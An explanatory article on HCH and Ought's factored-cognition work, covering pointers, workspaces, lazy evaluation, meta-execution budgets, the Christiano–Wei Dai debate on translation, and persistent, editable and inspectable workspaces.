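# Pointers, Workspaces and Lazy Evaluation in HCH-Style Question Answering

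## Question-answering trees and the limit on what one reasoner can read

A question-answering tree divides a question that is too big for one reasoner among several. One reasoner receives the question, asks others smaller questions, and uses their answers to write its own. The others can do the same with the questions they receive, so the work branches. Ought, a non-profit research laboratory, calls the general approach factored cognition, which means solving hard problems through many small, mostly independent pieces of thinking. Much of the interest in it comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

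The idealised version of such a tree is HCH, a deliberately recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in January 2016. A person, H, has a question-answering machine on her desk. When she types in a question, the machine returns the answer H herself would give if she had that question and the same machine. The H who gives that answer can therefore consult another H through her own machine, and so on without end. Christiano wanted a precise way to define the judgement a person would reach with far more thinking than one person has time for. He considered HCH his best candidate, though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems. H can also be a language model, since the letter stands for any reasoner who handles one small step and sees only what someone has put in front of her.

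Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. It then gives her up to 100 assistants, who are copies of herself and equally able and motivated. Each assistant also has 15 minutes to work, but works so fast that she gets the answer as soon as she delegates the task. Ought calls this one step of amplification. If each assistant gets 100 assistants in turn, the tree contains 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 copies working for 15 minutes each. That is about 2,525 hours in total, or somewhat more than a year of full-time work. Another layer raises the total to roughly 250,000 hours, although nobody in the tree thinks for longer than 15 minutes.

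Ought's practical interest is in training data. A machine-learning system can imitate thinking only if somebody records the thinking in a form it can learn from, and the one concrete way Ought knows to do this is to have people deliberate through explicit actions in narrow contexts. Such deliberation is a central part of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Christiano's proposal for training AI systems. In the amplification step, a person works on a question with many copies of the current model as assistants. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the group's answers directly, and it becomes the assistant for the next round. If the learning were perfect, the model would get closer and closer to HCH. The hope is that a system trained this way would stay close to what the person wants even on questions where she could not check the answer herself, because every step was one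 she would have taken.

It is unclear whether a large tree of people who each think briefly can match one person who thinks for a long time, and Ought leaves open which tasks would stay out of reach. Someone who spends a year on a problem can ask a question, learn from the answer that it was the wrong question, and ask a better one, thousands of times. An H with 15 minutes can do this perhaps a dozen times. Her helpers' answers are much better than anything she could work out alone, but she still has to read and understand them and choose the next question. So a good deal depends on what one H can pass to another.

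### A small tree

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* writes the whole system as a function f(x, n), which takes a task x and returns a solution after at most n calls to H, each lasting 15 minutes. The simplest version is f(x, n) = H(x), which solves whatever H can solve in one sitting. A relay does better. For three calls it looks like this:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

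The innermost H goes first. She sees the task, the number of calls left after hers (two) and an empty starting note, and writes a partial answer for the next H to improve. The tree instead gives H helpers. In f(x, n) = H(x, H<sub>limit n</sub>), H gets the task and can call further Hs, up to n in all. With no bound on n, this is HCH.

To answer "What is 351 × 5019?", H uses a workspace, which is the record of her work on that one question. It holds the question, the sub-questions she has asked so far with their answers, and, at the end, her reply.

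| Moment | Sub-questions and answers in the workspace | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none |
| After two sub-questions | 300 × 5019 = 1,505,700; 50 × 5019 = 250,950 | none |
| End | the same, plus 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019 = 1,761,669 | 1,761,669 |

A separate H handles each sub-question in her own workspace. The H who multiplies 300 by 5019 doesn't know that the larger question involves 351, and she may split her own question again, say into 3 × 5019 and a multiplication by 100. The H at the top does no hard multiplication. She splits the original question and notices that 1 × 5019 needs no helper.

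The example assumes that answers come back at once, but real people take time to reply. Ought considers what should happen to H's 15 minutes while she waits. Stopping her clock would give her extra time to think, which breaks the constraint the exercise depends on. She could write a small program in advance to combine the answers, but then she couldn't look at one answer before deciding what to ask next. Ought prefers to stop the clock and have a new worker take over the workspace when the answer arrives, so anything the earlier worker didn't write down is lost.

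A context is what one H sees of a workspace at one moment. It matters in this arrangement because a worker who takes over halfway has no other information. If two workers receive the same context, the system treats them as the same H.

To keep the tree from growing forever, Ought also gives each workspace a budget, following a rule from Christiano's early program ALBA. When H asks a sub-question, she sets the maximum share of her budget it may use, and when the answer returns, the system deducts what the helper actually used. For example, if H has 20 steps and allows 5 for 300 × 5019, but the helper uses only 3, she has 17 left.

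### Messages and pointers

So far, all information travels as text that someone has to read. Suppose the task is to sort a list of a million elements. H has 900 seconds, so she would have to read more than 1,100 elements a second just to finish reading the question. More helpers don't solve this, because she would have to copy their portions of the list into the sub-questions, and she doesn't have time even to read them. The reply has the same problem, since a sorted list is as long as an unsorted one. Adding layers to the tree doesn't increase how much text can pass through H at the top. Ought uses this example to show that both the relay and the plain tree fail on a task that any computer does in a moment.

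The remedy is the pointer, an old idea in programming. A pointer is a short name that stands for an object without showing its contents, and a message here is a piece of text that may contain pointers. Ought takes its notation, which nests messages inside other messages, from earlier work called annotated functional programming. To ask "What is 300 × 5019?", H puts square brackets around the parts she wants to pass as objects and writes "What is [300] * [5019]?". Her helper sees "What is #1 * #2?". Both pointers are locked, so their contents stay hidden until somebody opens them.

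The helper can unlock #2, which puts 5019 in her context. Or she can leave both pointers locked and ask another H "Is #1 equal to 1?", which passes the object along without her reading it. If the answer is yes, she can correctly reply with #2 without having seen the number it points to.

Pointers also let H read a long text a little at a time. Ought's example is a novel stored as a linked list, where each item holds one sentence and a pointer to the next item. H is asked "Summarize the book #1". She unlocks #1 and finds "Who is John Galt?", the opening line of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, and a pointer #2. After unlocking #2 and #3, she has three sentences in her context and a locked pointer, #4, to the rest of the novel. She can keep reading or ask a helper to summarise #4. Ought notes that pointers can also take other forms, such as arrows for turning a page forwards and back.

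A chain is only good for reading in order, though, because reaching the last sentence requires opening every link before it. If each message instead held pointers to the two halves of its part of the text, 20 unlockings would be enough to reach any one of a million sentences, because 2<sup>20</sup> is a little over a million. The way the data is stored therefore has a large effect on how much work the question-answering tree requires.

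Pointers make sorting the million-element list manageable. H receives "Sort #1". Without unlocking anything, she asks for the first and second halves of #1, asks helpers to sort each half, and asks for a merge of the two sorted halves. The H who does the merging unlocks the first element of each half, compares the two, and replies with the smaller one followed by a pointer to the merge of the remaining elements. No H reads more than two elements at a time, and the top-level H receives the sorted list as a single pointer.

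Ought wants all such objects to be functional, meaning that they never change once created. This keeps the instructions for H simple. Since she can't alter an object that a distant part of the tree is using, her only effect on the world is her reply, so she only has to return whatever is most helpful to the agent who asked. If she could change shared data, she would also have to consider how her changes affect people she cannot see.

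### Weak and strong HCH

The two versions of HCH differ in what a message may contain. In weak HCH, H and her helpers exchange only plain text of limited length. In strong HCH, messages can also contain pointers, which let the recipient look up stored information or question another helper. Many people use plain "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano came to use it for the strong one.

In strong HCH, a pointer can stand for an agent as well as for data. Ought marks these pointers with an @ sign. Suppose @1 is an agent that has not yet received any message. H asks it for the size of a football field and gets back an answer along with @2, which is the same agent after that exchange. She can then ask @2 "What about a soccer field?", which would make no sense to an agent that had not seen the first question. All the versions remain available, so H can return to @1 or @2 as often as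 she likes. She can also pass them to other agents. In one of Ought's examples, H tells an agent to let @2 and @3 debate a question, #1, and to return a list of their arguments.

A real person can't be returned to an earlier state of mind. Ought handles this the same way it handles the time limit. A different worker picks up the workspace as it stood at that earlier point, though her state of mind will only roughly match the previous worker's. How well this works must depend on how much of the previous worker's thinking is in the notes.

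### Eager and lazy evaluation

In the sorting example, the H who merged two lists replied with a pointer to "the merge of whatever remains", which she could do before anyone had worked out that merge. Under eager evaluation, the merge is already worked out by the time she replies, but under lazy evaluation it is not.

Eager evaluation does the work as soon as someone asks for it, like a librarian who receives a reading list and immediately photocopies every article on it. Lazy evaluation delays the work until someone needs the result. The librarian would instead hand over a list of shelf marks and copy an article when the reader asks to see it. In a question-answering tree, a locked pointer to an answer is like a shelf mark, and the helper starts work when someone unlocks it.

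People also say "lazy" when they only mean that the asker does not wait. Our librarian and some colleagues might start copying all the articles at once while the reader does something else, waiting only if she needs a copy that isn't ready. This saves the reader time but doesn't reduce the librarians' work. Suppose H asks ten sub-questions, each needing 15 minutes of a helper's time, but reads only two of the answers, one after the other.

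| How the system runs the ten sub-questions | Helpers' total work | H's waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Eagerly, one by one, with H waiting for each | 150 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Eagerly, all at once, with H waiting only for what she reads | 150 minutes | up to 15 minutes |
| Lazily, each one when H unlocks its pointer | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Lazy evaluation is slower for H here than running everything at once, but it takes a fifth of the labour. If she had ended up reading all ten answers, it would have saved no labour. Ought also discusses serial and parallel execution under a separate heading from eager and lazy evaluation. It says only that delaying sub-tasks until the final answer needs them, and then doing them in only as much detail as the reader of that answer requires, might reduce the amount of human work.

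In the sorting example, lazy evaluation can avoid most of the work. Merge sorting a million elements takes up to about 19 million comparisons. If H has a pointer to the sorted list and only wants the smallest element, each merge finds its first element and stops, for a total of 999,999 comparisons. Asking for the smallest element directly would take the same number, but with lazy evaluation she doesn't need to know in advance that it is all she wants.

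Ought treats laziness as out of scope for the question of what amplified thinking could achieve in theory, because it changes the number of calls to H but not what the system can reach. That seems right for finite tasks with a large enough budget, but it is less clear for infinite objects. A helper who tries to list all the prime numbers before replying never replies, whereas one who answers "2, and the rest is behind #1" gives H something she can use.

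### Who built what

Christiano's description of HCH dates from 29 January 2016. Strong HCH, the nested messages of annotated functional programming, and meta-execution followed. Meta-execution combines the first two with indirection, which means that H works out how to decide instead of deciding directly. Ought's taxonomy, mostly a review of Christiano's work, came out in March 2018.

In a progress update that July, Ought (2018) reported that it had tentatively chosen one of the approaches as a target and had since released two open-source prototypes. Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built Mosaic, a web application in which people create and edit trees of questions with pointers. It had no automation, did not schedule work among several users and, by Ought's account, still had usability problems. Ben Weinstein-Raun built Patchwork, a command-line program. Its listed features include pointers,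 caching (storing H's action for a context and repeating it when that context recurs) and lazy evaluation, which implements the taxonomy's one-sentence suggestion about delaying sub-tasks.

At the end of the year Ought (2018) announced Patchwork's successor, Affable, which Derek Elkins wrote in Haskell as a platform for trying out several designs. Ought describes it as effectively an interpreter for a simple functional language. Ought continued its experiments with human participants, and in January 2020 it published a technical report on judging arguments about film reviews one step at a time. By September 2022 it was releasing tools for systems in which language models take the role of H. These included the Interactive Composition Explorer, a Python library for writing and debugging programs made of many language-model calls, and an accompanying tutorial.

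## How meta-execution builds a decision from small questions

Strong HCH starts from a question that somebody wants answered, whereas meta-execution starts from an agent that has to act and turns the choice of its next action into a question. Christiano begins with an efficient agent that competently pursues some set of values. He wants to combine many copies of it into a slower agent that has the same values but is more capable and harder to break. Each copy acts as an H, taking one small step towards deciding what the combined agent should do next.

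### The first message and the four operations

A run begins with one message, which in Christiano's example is "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" Here [red] and [blue] are pointers. The state is whatever the agent remembers from earlier, and the input is whatever it has just received, such as a user's request. Either could be very large. The H who gets this message sees the sentence and the two pointers, but not what they point to.

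H has four operations: she can unlock a pointer to see the part it hides, create a new agent and get a pointer to it, send an agent a message and see its reply, or write a reply of her own. Her own reply goes to whoever asked her and ends her work. When the first H replies, she tells the whole system what to do.

Christiano's *alba*, the code he wrote to make his proposals precise, turns these operations into typed commands. "View #3" unlocks a pointer. "Ask" creates an agent and sends it a question, while "ask@2" sends a question to an existing agent. "Reply" ends the work, and an extra command, "reflect", gives H a pointer to herself. Every message she receives starts with a pointer to its sender, so if she doesn't understand a question she can ask the sender what it means. She builds larger messages by putting the parts in round brackets, such as a pair made of (the city of Paris) and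 (the country France). She can't type plain numbers, and Christiano admits it is very easy to type 3 when you mean #3.

### Finding the smallest of three numbers

Christiano's own illustration of a message asks for the smallest element of a list according to a particular agent, one who can say which of two things is larger. Suppose the list holds 8, 3 and 5, and that the comparing agent is @1. The list is a chain of messages:

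| Pointer | What H sees when she unlocks it |
|---|---|
| #1 | the list with first element #2 and remaining elements #3 |
| #2 | 8 |
| #3 | the list with first element #4 and remaining elements #5 |
| #4 | 3 |
| #5 | the list with first element #6 and remaining elements #7 |
| #6 | 5 |
| #7 | the empty list |

An H somewhere in the tree, here called H1, receives the question "What is the smallest element in #1 according to @1?" The table shows one way the run could go. In the real program each H may see different names for the same objects, but the table keeps the names fixed to make the run easier to follow.

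| Who | Action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | view #1 | the list with first element #2 and remaining elements #3 |
| H1 | view #3 | the list with first element #4 and remaining elements #5 |
| H1 | ask "What is the smallest element in #3 according to @1?" | H1 waits for H2 |
| H2 | view #3 | the list with first element #4 and remaining elements #5 |
| H2 | view #5 | the list with first element #6 and remaining elements #7 |
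| H2 | ask "What is the smallest element in #5 according to @1?" | H2 waits for H3 |
| H3 | view #5 | the list with first element #6 and remaining elements #7 |
| H3 | view #7 | the empty list |
| H3 | reply "#6" | H2 receives #6 |
| H2 | ask @1 "Which of #4 and #6 is larger?" | #6 |
| H2 | reply "#4" | H1 receives #4 |
| H1 | ask @1 "Which of #2 and #4 is larger?" | #2 |
| H1 | reply "#4" | the asker receives #4 |

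H1 unlocks #3 only to check that there is more than one element, then passes it on. H3 finds that nothing follows #6, so #6 is the smallest element of a list of one. Only @1 sees any numbers, when it unlocks the two elements it compares. If the list held cities and @1 ranked them by rainfall, H1, H2 and H3 could make exactly the same moves, which is why caching works so well with pointers.

### The budget

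Christiano gives the first agent a budget of, for instance, 10⁹ operations. Viewing an object or sending a message uses 1 operation. H passes on part of her budget with each question she asks, and any unused part can be returned, as in the rule that Ought adopted. An H with no budget left has to reply at once, but she may reply with an error message that asks for more and explains why she went over budget.

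In the run above, suppose H1 starts with 20 operations and gives 12 to H2 and 3 to @1 for a comparison. H2 gives 4 to H3 and 3 to @1 for another comparison. Each time, the comparing agent uses 2 operations to unlock two pointers and returns the remaining 1.

| | Starts with | Spends herself | Passes on | Gets back | Has left when she replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 20 | 4 | 12 + 3 | 4 + 1 | 6 |
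| H2 | 12 | 4 | 4 + 3 | 2 + 1 | 4 |
| H3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The whole run takes 14 operations. Every view and every message uses one, and an H with none left can only reply, so every run must end.

H has to decide how many operations to pass down before she knows how hard the question is. If H1 had given H2 only 5 operations, H2 could have used 2 to look and 1 to ask, and passed the last 2 to H3. H3 would have answered #6, but H2 would have had no operations left for the comparison. Her best reply would have been that the answer is either #4 or #6, and H1 could have finished from there. The method therefore depends a good deal on H writing useful replies when she runs out of operations.

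A budget of 10⁹ operations also reflects Christiano's assumption that H is a digital agent the system can copy and run at will. At ten seconds per operation, a person would take more than 300 years to use up that budget.

### Turning the reply into an action

The first H replies with a message, which may be a sentence containing several locked pointers. A computer can't carry that out directly, so Christiano has the system keep asking H about the message, with questions so narrow that software can read the answers.

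The system first asks H, "What string should the agent output?" and then, "And what state should the agent end up in?" H's reply about the string is another message, so the system asks for the string's first character and for the rest of the string. It then asks for the character's ASCII code, the number computers use to represent it, and asks whether that number is zero and whether it is even or odd. The replies to these simplest questions should be "yes" or "no", and if H sends anything else, the system asks again.

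If the agent should output the answer from the run above, the string is the single character "3", whose ASCII code is 51. Christiano doesn't explain how to get from "even or odd" to the whole number, but repeated halving works. Halving 51 and rounding down each time gives 25, 12, 6, 3, 1 and 0. With odd as 1 and even as 0, the answers read backwards give 110011, which is 51 in binary. This takes 13 yes-or-no questions, seven about zero and six about evenness, plus six requests for the next half. That is very slow for one digit, but no H ever has to write out the whole output, so the output can be as long as the budget allows.

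The new state is already a message, so the system stores it unchanged. When the next input arrives, the first message points to that state, so the agent's memory can be far larger than any H could read.

### Why nothing ever changes

Meta-execution also follows the rule that messages and agents never change. If H asks an agent to sort the list [purple], she gets back a pointer to a new list, and [purple] still points to the unsorted one.

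Copying a tree can take little work, because the new tree can share most of its parts with the old one. To add an element to the front of a million-element list, H writes one message that points to the new element and to the old list. Replacing the last element of a chain takes much more work, because H also has to write a new copy of every link before it. If the list is a balanced tree, the same replacement needs about 20 new messages.

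Christiano grants that many other models of computation would work equally well, but he argues for this one based on what H has to know. In an ordinary program, parts of memory change all the time, and each program has its own conventions about who may change what. Suppose H receives the request "Sort #1" in a system where she can rearrange #1 itself. If the asker only wants a sorted list, she can go ahead. But if another H is relying on the original order, perhaps because it records when the items arrived, sorting #1 would ruin that H's work. A programmer would look up the convention, but H can't, because she sees only one question and a few pointers.

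Any such convention would therefore have to be part of H from the beginning and suit every task the system might meet. Christiano thinks the only candidate simple enough is the idea H already has, to some degree, of what it means to answer a question accurately and helpfully. That idea is all she needs if she can't change anything.

Christiano presents this as an argument from simplicity. He said he would be curious to hear of another approach that seemed comparably natural. The argument also depends on the tree having no contact with the outside world, since a conversation with a real user changes with every message. Ought suggests a limited exception, a kind of pointer that nobody can copy. If H passes such a pointer to a helper, H loses it, and sending a message to the user through it uses it up and returns a fresh one. Two Hs could then never talk to the user at the same time. Ought's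 alternative, which is closer to Christiano's own design, puts everything observed so far behind a pointer in the first message and starts a new run whenever something new happens.

### The extra level

The system described so far is strong HCH with nested messages, plus what Christiano calls a level of indirection. Ought explains this indirection most clearly. Let M be any of the question-answering mechanisms, and let MH be that mechanism with H as its reasoner. Now replace H with a procedure X, so that M gives X each context it would have shown to H. X gives MH a new task, which is to decide what to do about the context behind pointer #1, and returns the action MH chooses. Since X is built from MH, the full system is M with MH inside it, or MMH.

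The context behind #1 can be split into very small pieces. In Ought's example, unlocking #1 shows a question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3. Unlocking #2 shows a word that starts with letter #4 and continues with letters #5, and unlocking #4 shows the letter "R". The full question is a request to read a book and explain why a character did something, but an H might contribute to the answer after seeing only the "R".

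Under meta-execution, H1 in the list example would never read "What is the smallest element in #1 according to @1?" Instead, a tree of Hs would have to work out that the hidden text asks for an element of a list, which list it is, and that a sensible first action is to unlock it. The next action would need another tree. The run above contains 19 actions (14 operations and 5 replies), counting those of the comparing agent. If each decision took 50 steps, finding the smallest of three numbers would take H 950 steps.

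Liam Donovan asked on the forum LessWrong what would remain without this level. His best guess was that the tree would then start from the specific question somebody wants answered, rather than the generic question of what the agent should do next. He also wondered whether the indirection is meant to make the system more secure and the rest of the design to make it more capable.

His first guess fits Christiano's code, which writes the whole construction as Meta(HCH(A)). The inner part, HCH(A), takes messages in and gives messages out, and it does everything in the run above. The outer part must then be what poses the generic question and turns the final message into an action. Without it, the construction is strong HCH. Ought's MMH appears to go further than a single use of this composition by making the resulting agent the reasoner inside another tree. Repeated amplification would do the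 same, since the agent from one round becomes the assistant in the next.

Donovan's second guess is only partly right. The extra level is supposed to keep text that might make H malfunction away from any single H, a claim that a later section examines. But according to Ought, it also saves labour, because an action H chooses without seeing the whole context is also correct for every other context that looks the same to H.

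### Meanings as nested pointers

It isn't obvious how the system could understand a sentence that nobody reads in full. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this problem in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a post criticizing Christiano's approach, and in the discussion below it, using translation as his test case. Suppose H translates better than the best machine but sees only tiny inputs. The only method Wei Dai could think of was for H to imitate the machine's neural network by hand, as a "human transistor" who ignores everything she knows about either language.

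Christiano replied that H could use another method, in which the tree would first turn the source text into a representation of its meaning, made of nested messages, and then turn that representation into text in the other language. In his example, H is told to list the most plausible meanings she can think of for "something you design for the present". One meaning, in which "the present" is the current time, looks roughly like this when each part has its own pointer. Letters stand for things that appear more than once. T is the thing, P is the person addressed, and D is the act of designing.

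| Pointer | Contents |
|---|---|
| #1 | an expression that refers to T and whose use implies #2 |
| #2 | there is a P such that #3 and #4 |
| #3 | the speaker is addressing P |
| #4 | P regularly does D, which is #5 |
| #5 | designing T for the purpose #6 |
| #6 | being used at the time when D happens |

An H who wants to know who the speaker is talking to needs only #1, #2 and #3. If "the present" were read as a gift, the message would be nested differently. The letters are necessary because the meaning refers back to itself. D is an act of designing something for use during D, and a message that never changes once written cannot contain a pointer to itself.

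Wei Dai asked for a longer example and picked a subtly ambiguous sentence, which says that some of the undisciplined children in a certain class "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time." In the procedure Christiano sketched, H goes through the ways of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, she asks for the most plausible meanings of each part and how plausible each meaning is. Then she asks what each pair of meanings could mean together and how plausible the combination is. For example, cutting just before "couldn't" gives a noun phrase that refers to something and a verb phrase that says something about whatever it attaches to, and the combined meaning applies the second to the first. To judge plausibility, further Hs consider what would follow if the meaning were true, or how else a speaker could have expressed it.

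The sentence has 20 words, so it can be cut in 19 places, and each part can be cut again. Trying every cut down to single words takes 3<sup>19</sup> requests for the meanings of a phrase, or about 1.16 billion, and these alone would exceed Christiano's budget of 10⁹. Nearly all of them are repeats, since the sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words. Christiano says that the whole tree is exponentially slow. He would expect to find the second reading, in which the undisciplined children in general tended not to sit still, only by going much deeper, perhaps by searching a large database for that use of "some of".

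Wei Dai's main objection is that people don't appear to understand language by assembling meaning this way. A translator's knowledge may be stored in something like the connection weights of a large neural network, which she can't inspect. She can use that knowledge only on the kind of input she learned from, which is a whole sentence in context, so most of her skill doesn't help with a fragment. He expects the result to be an overly literal reader that misses ambiguity, because people with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence has two meanings.

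Another participant pointed out that an H who sees only one word still understands that word. She can think of sentences in which it would be ambiguous and say what it would mean in each, but she isn't allowed to know which sentence she is dealing with. Listing the possible meanings helps somewhat, but the expert's work then becomes choosing among them, and another H has to do that while seeing equally little.

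Christiano accepted part of the objection. He proposed breaking tasks down anyway, with an impoverished H who can handle only roughly the billion most common small questions. The system would have to make up for what it lost by learning from outside sources, such as the database of sentences. Wei Dai doubted that this would be enough. An H who assembles meanings explicitly needs to know a lot of linguistics, and linguists may themselves lack some concept that the task requires. Today's translation programs learn to translate without this knowledge, so the tree might depend on a skill that is harder for a machine to learn than translation. Christiano agreed that this is a general restriction on his approach.

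The two also discussed how such a system could learn from a customer who says that a translation was wrong. A programmer can check whether one function's output looks sensible, but here no H understands enough of the computation to do that. One participant suggested starting from the correct answer at the top, asking how each sub-answer would have to change to produce it, and working downwards. This would visit each question in the tree once. Wei Dai objected that several sub-answers could be jointly responsible, or that the fault could lie in how H combined them. Christiano didn't expect to use this kind of repair. He would instead add the mistake to a store of experience and rely on whatever part of the system makes decisions from that store. Neither had worked out a mechanism.

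Christiano would represent what a user wants the same way he would represent what a sentence means. A message might read that in situations of kind #1 the user mostly cares about #2, but that this could change if the system were able to influence any of #3. Each pointer would lead to a large subtree with the relevant facts and the conditions under which the user would change her mind. Wei Dai asked whether this requires a theory of value that nobody has yet. Christiano thought the system could improvise at first and become more formal over time, as people do.

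The only evidence for this proposal is one phrase written out in detail and one sentence sketched in outline. Christiano's confidence came from a game in which somebody names a task that seems hard to divide and he suggests a division, and he found it very hard to get stuck. But each division shows only that a person who understands the whole task can divide it. Meta-execution depends on the stronger claim that a tree of people who each see a fragment would also divide it.

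### Why Ought put it off

*Networks of Workspaces* describes the practical system that Ought thought worth building first and leaves meta-execution for the long run. The first stage has pointers, a tree of questions, workspaces that people can edit and improve, and perhaps caching. Later stages add conversation with the outside world and then reflection. Ought also leaves out pointers to agents. It doubts that they add much once there are pointers to data, because an agent who works for a few minutes can't build up much memory worth returning to.

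Ought did see a reason to want meta-execution eventually. Stored actions can replace people only in contexts that have come up before, so without indirection a system can never fully automate its response to a new context. With indirection, the new context is behind a pointer, and the Hs who examine its parts may be taking only actions that some H has taken before.

Until the store is large enough to decide something without people, every action on the actual task requires a large amount of human work one level up. The figure of 950 steps for three numbers is invented, but it illustrates the problem, and a useful task would involve thousands of object-level actions. Christiano acknowledged the same problem in his own code. One version memorises what its user does and asks her whenever a situation is new. He says it works, "but good luck getting it to do anything."

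Ought adds that the basic tree has to run fairly smoothly first, since meta-execution uses that same tree to choose each action. If Hs often misread a question when they can see all of it, they are unlikely to do better when they see it only in pieces. Such problems are easier to find and fix on applied tasks. Ought also saw little downside to waiting, because a working system can switch at any time from an H who acts on the task to an H who only helps decide what the action should be. The code for the tree would carry over, but probably few of the stored actions would, since what a person does after reading a whole question is weak evidence of what she would do if she saw it one letter at a time.

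## Workspaces that are fixed, edited or inspected

In the designs described so far, H's workspace closes once she replies, and whoever asked has to work with that reply. According to Ought's taxonomy, if the H at the top makes a serious mistake, the overall answer is wrong however good her helpers were. A wrong reply further down can also make it wrong, unless the H who uses that reply is careful enough to catch the mistake.

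H can limit the damage she might do by handling only a tiny part of the question and passing on the rest. She still has to divide the question well and tell the asker how far to trust her reply. Her helpers will find it hard to notice a bad division, because each sees only her own sub-question, which may look sensible.

More helpers also mean more chances for a mistake. In the tree of 10,101 copies, suppose each H gives one reply that the final answer depends on, and gets it wrong once in 10,000 times. The chance that every reply is right is only about 36%. Ought concludes that a system has to become more reliable as it becomes more capable. Ought's mechanisms for keeping workspaces open to correction, asking an earlier agent follow-up questions, and inspecting the record of the whole computation might help with this.

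### Workspaces that stay open

In the basic tree, H can add to a workspace but can't remove anything. Ought considers allowing edits. A workspace could have named slots, for example, so that when H assigns a new sub-question to slot A, the answer overwrites whatever A held before. Each H then only has to make one small change, and the next H can correct it. But once an H sends a reply, the workspace closes and any remaining mistakes stay in it.

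With persistence, workspaces stay open after a reply. The system can show any workspace to a new H at any time, and she makes a small improvement or passes if she can't see one. A question can start with an empty answer that improves as people add notes and sub-questions. If H changes a reply, the system passes the change to the parent workspace, which asked the question, and marks the parent as stale, meaning some H needs to look at it again. If H rewords a sub-question, the workspace that answers it also becomes stale.

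The multiplication 351 × 5019 can show how many workspaces one correction affects. Suppose the tree has eight workspaces, and the H who worked out 3 × 5019 forgot the ten in 5019.

| Workspace | Question | Reply with the mistake | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 351 × 5019 | 1,758,669 | 1,761,669 |
| B | 300 × 5019 | 1,502,700 | 1,505,700 |
| B1 | 3 × 5019 | 15,027 | 15,057 |
| B2 | B1's reply × 100 | 1,502,700 | 1,505,700 |
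| C | 50 × 5019 | 250,950 | 250,950 |
| C1 | 5 × 5019 | 25,095 | 25,095 |
| C2 | C1's reply × 10 | 250,950 | 250,950 |
| D | B's reply + C's reply + 5019 | 1,758,669 | 1,761,669 |

Later, an H who is looking for something to improve opens B1 and spots the mistake. If each visit allows one change, and the sub-questions contain written-out numbers, the correction takes this route:

| Visit | Workspace | What H changes | What becomes stale |
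|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1 | the reply, to 15,057 | B |
| 2 | B | the sub-question for B2, to 15,057 × 100 | B2 |
| 3 | B2 | the reply, to 1,505,700 | B |
| 4 | B | the reply, to 1,505,700 | A |
| 5 | A | the first number in the sub-question for D | D |
| 6 | D | the reply, to 1,761,669 | A |
| 7 | A | the reply, to 1,761,669 | nothing |

The correction takes seven visits to five workspaces, and nobody reopens C, C1 or C2. Building the tree took 15 actions, counting each sub-question and each reply, so starting again would take about twice as much work. A correction can also stop early. If the original question had been whether 351 × 5019 is more than a million, the H at the top would see the new product, leave her "yes" as it was, and have nothing to pass on.

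Persistence saves much more work in a big tree, provided the mistake is near the bottom. In a tree with 100 assistants for each H and 10,101 workspaces, a wrong reply in the lowest layer affects only the two workspaces above it, plus any neighbours whose questions used it. A bad division at the top could change all 100 sub-questions and, through them, the other 10,000 workspaces. Persistence therefore saves much less work when the mistake is in a question than when it is in an answer.

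Repeated visits also may not make a tree reliable, because a later H can spoil a correct reply. Suppose an H who opens a wrong workspace fixes it half the time, and an H who opens a correct one breaks it once in 100 times. After many visits, the share of wrong workspaces settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5), or about 2%, however accurate the first answers were. If only 1% of the first answers were wrong, the extra visits would have raised the error rate. So it is very important that H passes when she has nothing to add. Ought thought that persistence and error correction were related, but left open how to make the relation precise.

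### Asking an earlier agent again

In strong HCH, an H who doubts an answer can send a follow-up question to the agent who gave it. For example, an H working on B who doubts 15,027 could ask the agent behind B1, "How did you get this?"

This works well in Christiano's setting, where every earlier version of a digital agent stays available. But, as Ought says, "Humans are not functional data structures", so a different worker has to read the workspace and stand in for the earlier one. If B1 contains only the question and "15,027", the new worker can't tell where the number came from and can only redo the multiplication. If the notes say "3 × 5000 = 15,000 and 3 × 9 = 27", she can immediately see what went wrong. The first worker has to use part of her own 15 minutes to write such notes, without knowing whether anyone will ask.

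If follow-up questions may arrive after a reply, a workspace also has to hold more than one question, some notes and one reply. Ought suggests treating it as a running sequence of the agent's observations and actions. Messages never change in this design, so the follow-up gives the H who asked a better answer without correcting the original. Any other H who holds a pointer to 15,027 still has that answer.

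The memory problem affects edits too. One person who had worked on a workspace from the beginning would remember the notes she deleted, whereas a series of workers each see only the current version. Ought acknowledges that edits widen this gap between one person and a series of workers, but suspects that it may not matter. Instead of H spending 15 minutes on several actions that end in a reply, each H could have 15 minutes to make a single change to the workspace in front of her. The workspace would then need to preserve only enough information for the next person to improve it, rather than one person's train of thought.

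### Inspecting the whole computation

Some failures don't come from a mistake in any one workspace. Suppose a tree is adding up the distances a company's vans drive, and one helper replies in miles while another replies in kilometres. Both replies are accurate, and the H who adds them sees no sign that the units differ. Ought worries that large trees will break down in this way, even though every H acts sensibly on what she can see.

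Reflection is meant to address this. H uses a command that turns the tree of workspaces into an object behind a pointer, and she can then ask helpers about it as she would about a book. In the van example, she might ask whether all the distances in #1 use the same unit. Patchwork has a weak version of reflection.

The record could include the workspaces above H as well as those below. A helper who wants to know which unit would be most useful could then see why her question arose instead of asking the H who sent it. Ought adds that this works only if the written content of the workspaces matters more than what each H privately thought, so reflection depends on good notes about as much as follow-up questions do.

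The larger difficulty is that reasoning about a big computation is a big task, and each H can see only a small part of it. Ought divides the problem into two empirical questions: how large computations can get before they need something like reflection, and how large a computation has to be to reason about other computations. Ought writes that "we are in trouble" if the second size is greater than the first.

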